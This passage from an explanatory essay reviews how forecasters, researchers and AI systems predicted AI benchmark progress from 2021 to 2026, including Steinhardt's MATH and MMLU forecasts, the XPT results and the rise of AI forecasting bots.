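Cotra concluded more broadly that language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people. Her best evidence on researchers came from two surveys by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. In the 2016 survey, experts were reasonably calibrated overall but underestimated progress in language. In the mid-2022 survey, they expected that AI would take years to be able to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do so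 within months.

The surveys make it more plausible that the typical researcher would also have underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. They don't show that researchers would have done worse than the crowd, since the two groups answered different questions. The contest also doesn't fully support Cotra's verdict on superforecasters. She called the Hypermind entrants superforecasters, but anyone could enter, and even Lifland said he was not officially one.

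Steinhardt suggested that researchers who wanted to "defend their honor" register forecasts for the coming year. He registered his own that July, after a one-hour exercise with his research group.

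## Did later forecasts bear out Steinhardt's conclusions?

Later results confirmed Steinhardt's main conclusion, since most forecasters kept underestimating AI progress. But the results contradicted his ranking of the forecasters. In 2022 he thought researchers had underestimated progress even more than the Hypermind crowd, but researchers who registered formal forecasts did better than generalists. His own forecasts for 2023 were among the most accurate.

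### How Steinhardt arrived at 73%

Steinhardt registered his forecasts on 17 July 2022. They covered the best scores on MATH and MMLU as of 30 June 2023. For MATH, he made several rough estimates and combined them by intuition. He began by listing ways to improve on Minerva and guessing how many points each might add:

| Possible improvement | Likely gain in points | Upper limit, where he gave one |
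|---|---|---|
| A better way than voting to choose among solutions | 8 | 25 |
| Further training on more mathematical text | 5 | |
| Better prompts for chain of thought | 3 to 5 | 10 |
| A version of PaLM trained on more text, as Chinchilla was | 4 | |
| A larger model | about 2 | |

The upper limit of 25 points comes from problems where Minerva produced a correct solution but the vote among its solutions chose a wrong answer. The 62-billion-parameter model generated 256 solutions per problem. On at least 68% of problems, these included a correct and properly reasoned solution, about 25 percentage points more than the vote got right.

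Steinhardt based the figure for a better-trained PaLM on how much a larger model improves the score. He judged that Chinchilla performed about as well as a PaLM-style model four times larger. Making Minerva 8.7 times larger had added about 7 points. If every doubling in size adds the same number of points, a fourfold increase adds 7 × log 4 / log 8.7, or about 4.5 points.

He did not expect all of these improvements to happen. His median forecast, assuming Google or another large organisation made a serious attempt, was a gain of 21 points, to a score of 71%.

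Steinhardt got the same number by extrapolating past progress. The record on MATH had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, which he calculated as 2.9 points a month, though it is closer to 2.7. At 2.9 points a month, the record would reach 85.1% in another year. But progress on benchmarks often slows after a big early jump, so he guessed that it would be 60% as fast, which gives 71%.

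He also allowed for a 12% chance of no significant progress, which he had estimated from how often relevant papers appear, and for his tendency to guess too low. His combined median was 71%. He raised it to 73% because the Metaculus median was 74%, and he gave a 10% chance to a score below 55% and a 10% chance to one above 90%. This forecast allowed for little progress as well as another jump like Minerva's, whereas the 2021 forecasters had given a large jump almost no chance.

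For MMLU, Steinhardt noticed that Chinchilla held the record but Minerva was much better at science and mathematics, which make up 19 of the 57 subjects. A model that matched the better of the two on every subject would score 67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57, or 74.2%. Adding a year of progress at three-quarters of the past rate raised this to 85%, while adding 5 points for other easy improvements instead raised it to about 79%. His median forecast was 82%.

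### The scores in June 2023

| Benchmark | Steinhardt's median | Hypermind's median, July 2022 | Best score, 30 June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 73% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 82% | 72.5% | 86.4% |

The MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU score fell at his 66th percentile, so both were well within his range.

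Hypermind's entrants had until 14 August to revise their forecasts, so they could have read Steinhardt's. Their MATH forecast held up well. Its range was narrower than his but still included the result, and he scored it as better than his own. On MMLU, the result was far outside their range, as it had been the year before. Steinhardt had warned in July that the 72.5% forecast looked too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would already beat it.

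Steinhardt compared his forecasts with Metaculus' from the same day and judged that Metaculus had done slightly better. The site's users later became too optimistic about MATH. On the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, a later median forecast for June 2023 was 76.3%, and the actual score was just below the lower quartile of 70.7%.

Both records came from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. For MATH, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained it further on mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Steinhardt guessed at how much each change from Minerva had contributed:

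| Cause | Points |
|---|---|
| A better balance between model size and training text | +4 |
| A larger model | +5 |
| More training text overall | +2 |
| Training on the model's own correct solutions | +8 |
| Less further training on mathematics than Minerva had | −1 |
| Total | +18 |

The actual rise was 19.3 points, which leaves 1.3 unexplained. The breakdown is also speculative, since OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training data. The largest item is for a step in which Lightman and colleagues had GPT-4 write solutions to MATH's training problems, then trained the model on those with correct final answers. They did this only to standardise the layout, but Steinhardt suspected that it also raised accuracy, because a similar technique had raised another model's score on grade-school problems from 74% to 82%.

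Steinhardt's forecast was more accurate than the reasoning behind it. He had not thought of training a model on its own solutions, and he had forgotten that newer models would have more training text. He had expected the most improvement from a better method of choosing among solutions. Lightman and colleagues found one that added about 10 points, but they had developed it using problems from MATH's test set, which the rules did not allow.

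Steinhardt also judged the MATH question, and excluding this result helped him, because a score near 80% would have been about 7 points from his median instead of 3.4. But the question had banned using test problems from the start, and 80% would still have been inside his range. A disagreement over calculators was harder to settle. In August 2023, after the deadline, researchers reported 84.3% using a version of GPT-4 that could run code. One of MATH's creators argued that such scores shouldn't count because competitors sit these exams without calculators, but others replied that the question had no rule about this.

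The 2021 crowd's longer-range forecasts were less accurate than its first-year forecasts. For June 2023, it predicted 21% on MATH, which was 48.6 points too low, and 63.4% on MMLU, which was 23 points too low. Its forecast of 52% on MATH for June 2025 was at least 42.8 points too low, based on the result of Barnett's Metaculus question. Within a year of the 2021 forecast, after Minerva's release, Metaculus users gave a median forecast of 88% for June 2025, which was still too low but eliminated most of the earlier error.

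### Why Steinhardt changed his mind about researchers

In August 2023, Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first among the forecasters, followed by the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the superforecasters in the same tournament, and Hypermind. The ranking reversed his 2022 view of researchers.

Steinhardt gave two reasons for the reversal. Researchers who choose to register a forecast may know more than those who don't, and they may also try harder. His impression in 2022 came from hallway conversations, but the XPT experts wrote down numbers and could earn a little money for accuracy. He concluded that people should trust researchers' formal forecasts more than their casual remarks.

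There was little evidence for this in 2023. Steinhardt's own record consisted of two questions, and the XPT's questions were about 2024 and 2030, so none had resolved. He therefore compared its forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus. Results should exceed a calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile only 5% of the time. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score for 2024 would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MMLU, the figures were 50% and 30%. Both groups seemed to have underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts.

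Some of the experts' advantage may have come from reading the news sooner. The tournament's first round closed around the time Google published Minerva. In that round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the score Minerva had just reached. They raised their forecasts in the final round, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's report of the 2022 results as a reason not to underestimate progress again.

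### What the XPT found

The XPT's first results came out in 2025. The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, of which 38 had answers by then. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
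| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But better language models contributed to all four, so the experts' real advantage is much smaller. They still did better on every question, which supports Steinhardt's revised ranking.

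Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions, so the results don't show that experts are better forecasters in general. On climate technology, the experts did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the price was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, but the experts overestimated it by more.

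Specialists who tend to expect fast progress in their own field would produce both patterns, because their forecasts would be accurate for AI, where progress was fast, and too optimistic for hydrogen, where it was slow. The XPT results can't be used to distinguish this kind of optimism from real insight into AI.

Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than a simple formula that extended current trends. The participants who were most accurate in the short run held no distinctive view of the chance of human extinction, so the results help little in deciding whose long-range warnings to believe.

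### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict AI's progress during 2025. The research group Epoch AI later compared the 421 responses with the results:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
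| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts were much better than Hypermind's in 2021. Two medians were almost exactly right, and one of the benchmark forecasts was too high. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but a correction later raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the starting figure was already out of date.

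The respondents were not typical, since most worked or studied in AI and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected a longer wait forecast slightly better than the others, although a year of rapid progress should favor people who expect a shorter one. The difference was not statistically significant.

A panel with more conventional members was far too cautious about the same mathematics test, FrontierMath. The writer Benjamin Todd joined this Forecasting Research Institute panel in August 2025 and predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

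Todd blames two mistakes. He hedged between the old pace of progress and the faster pace of 2024, and he misread low scores. Near the bottom of the scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the comparable step from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. A forecaster in 2021 could easily have misread GPT-2's 6.9% on MATH in the same way.

Ordinary researchers did much worse than those who entered forecasting tournaments. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026. The survey is better evidence than Steinhardt had in 2022 for his view that the typical researcher expects too little progress. It also fits his explanation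 for the reversal, since answering a survey takes less knowledge and effort than competing in a tournament.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that Lifland co-wrote, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised this to about 75%. In 2021, Lifland had predicted less progress than the Hypermind crowd, but *AI 2027* predicted more than occurred. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were also somewhat too optimistic.

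Forecasting errors in 2026 also varied by subject. A writer for Planned Obsolescence (2026) made ten predictions in January and checked them in August. AI had progressed much faster than predicted in mathematics. The writer had thought AI would probably solve the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad, after failing on the hardest one in 2025, and in July several systems got perfect scores. Progress in making videos and organising events was roughly as expected. No AI had planned a wedding on its own, and it was unclear whether one had managed a child's birthday party.

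### Have machines learned to forecast?

Steinhardt ended his 2022 post by asking whether machines would learn to forecast as quickly as they were learning mathematics. He had just helped create Autocast, a dataset of questions from past forecasting tournaments. It included news articles sorted by date, so researchers could give a model only what a human forecaster could have read at the time. The language models of 2022 did far worse than people on these questions.

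By the autumn of 2025, the best models were close to superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test using questions whose answers nobody yet knows. They trailed by 0.017 Brier points, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Models had improved by 0.015 over the previous year, so the institute, which runs the test, projected that they would catch up in November 2026. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* reported a system whose accuracy was already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'.

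The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reached the same conclusion about several systems. The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects instead that an AI system relying on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted to imply that American interest rates would stop rising, but superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, and a few well-chosen cases can't show who is more accurate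 overall.

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and machines answer the same new questions. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on 99 questions, on subjects such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Each side's forecast combined those of its members, and a score of zero would have meant a draw. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores for every season:

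| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two differences are too small to be statistically significant. In the summer, four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot.

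AI systems reached expert level in forecasting about as quickly as they did on MATH. The best MATH score passed the 90% scored by an Olympiad gold medallist less than four years after the dataset appeared, and the best AI systems roughly matched professional forecasters about four years after the Autocast forecasting dataset appeared.

Their forecasts of AI itself have been less impressive. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI announced its solution to one in September. Some experts told Alexander that these errors don't show that AI is especially hard to forecast. They have a point, because a single burst of faster progress can make dozens of forecasts too low at once.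 But a single burst explains one year's errors better than it explains underestimates in 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026.
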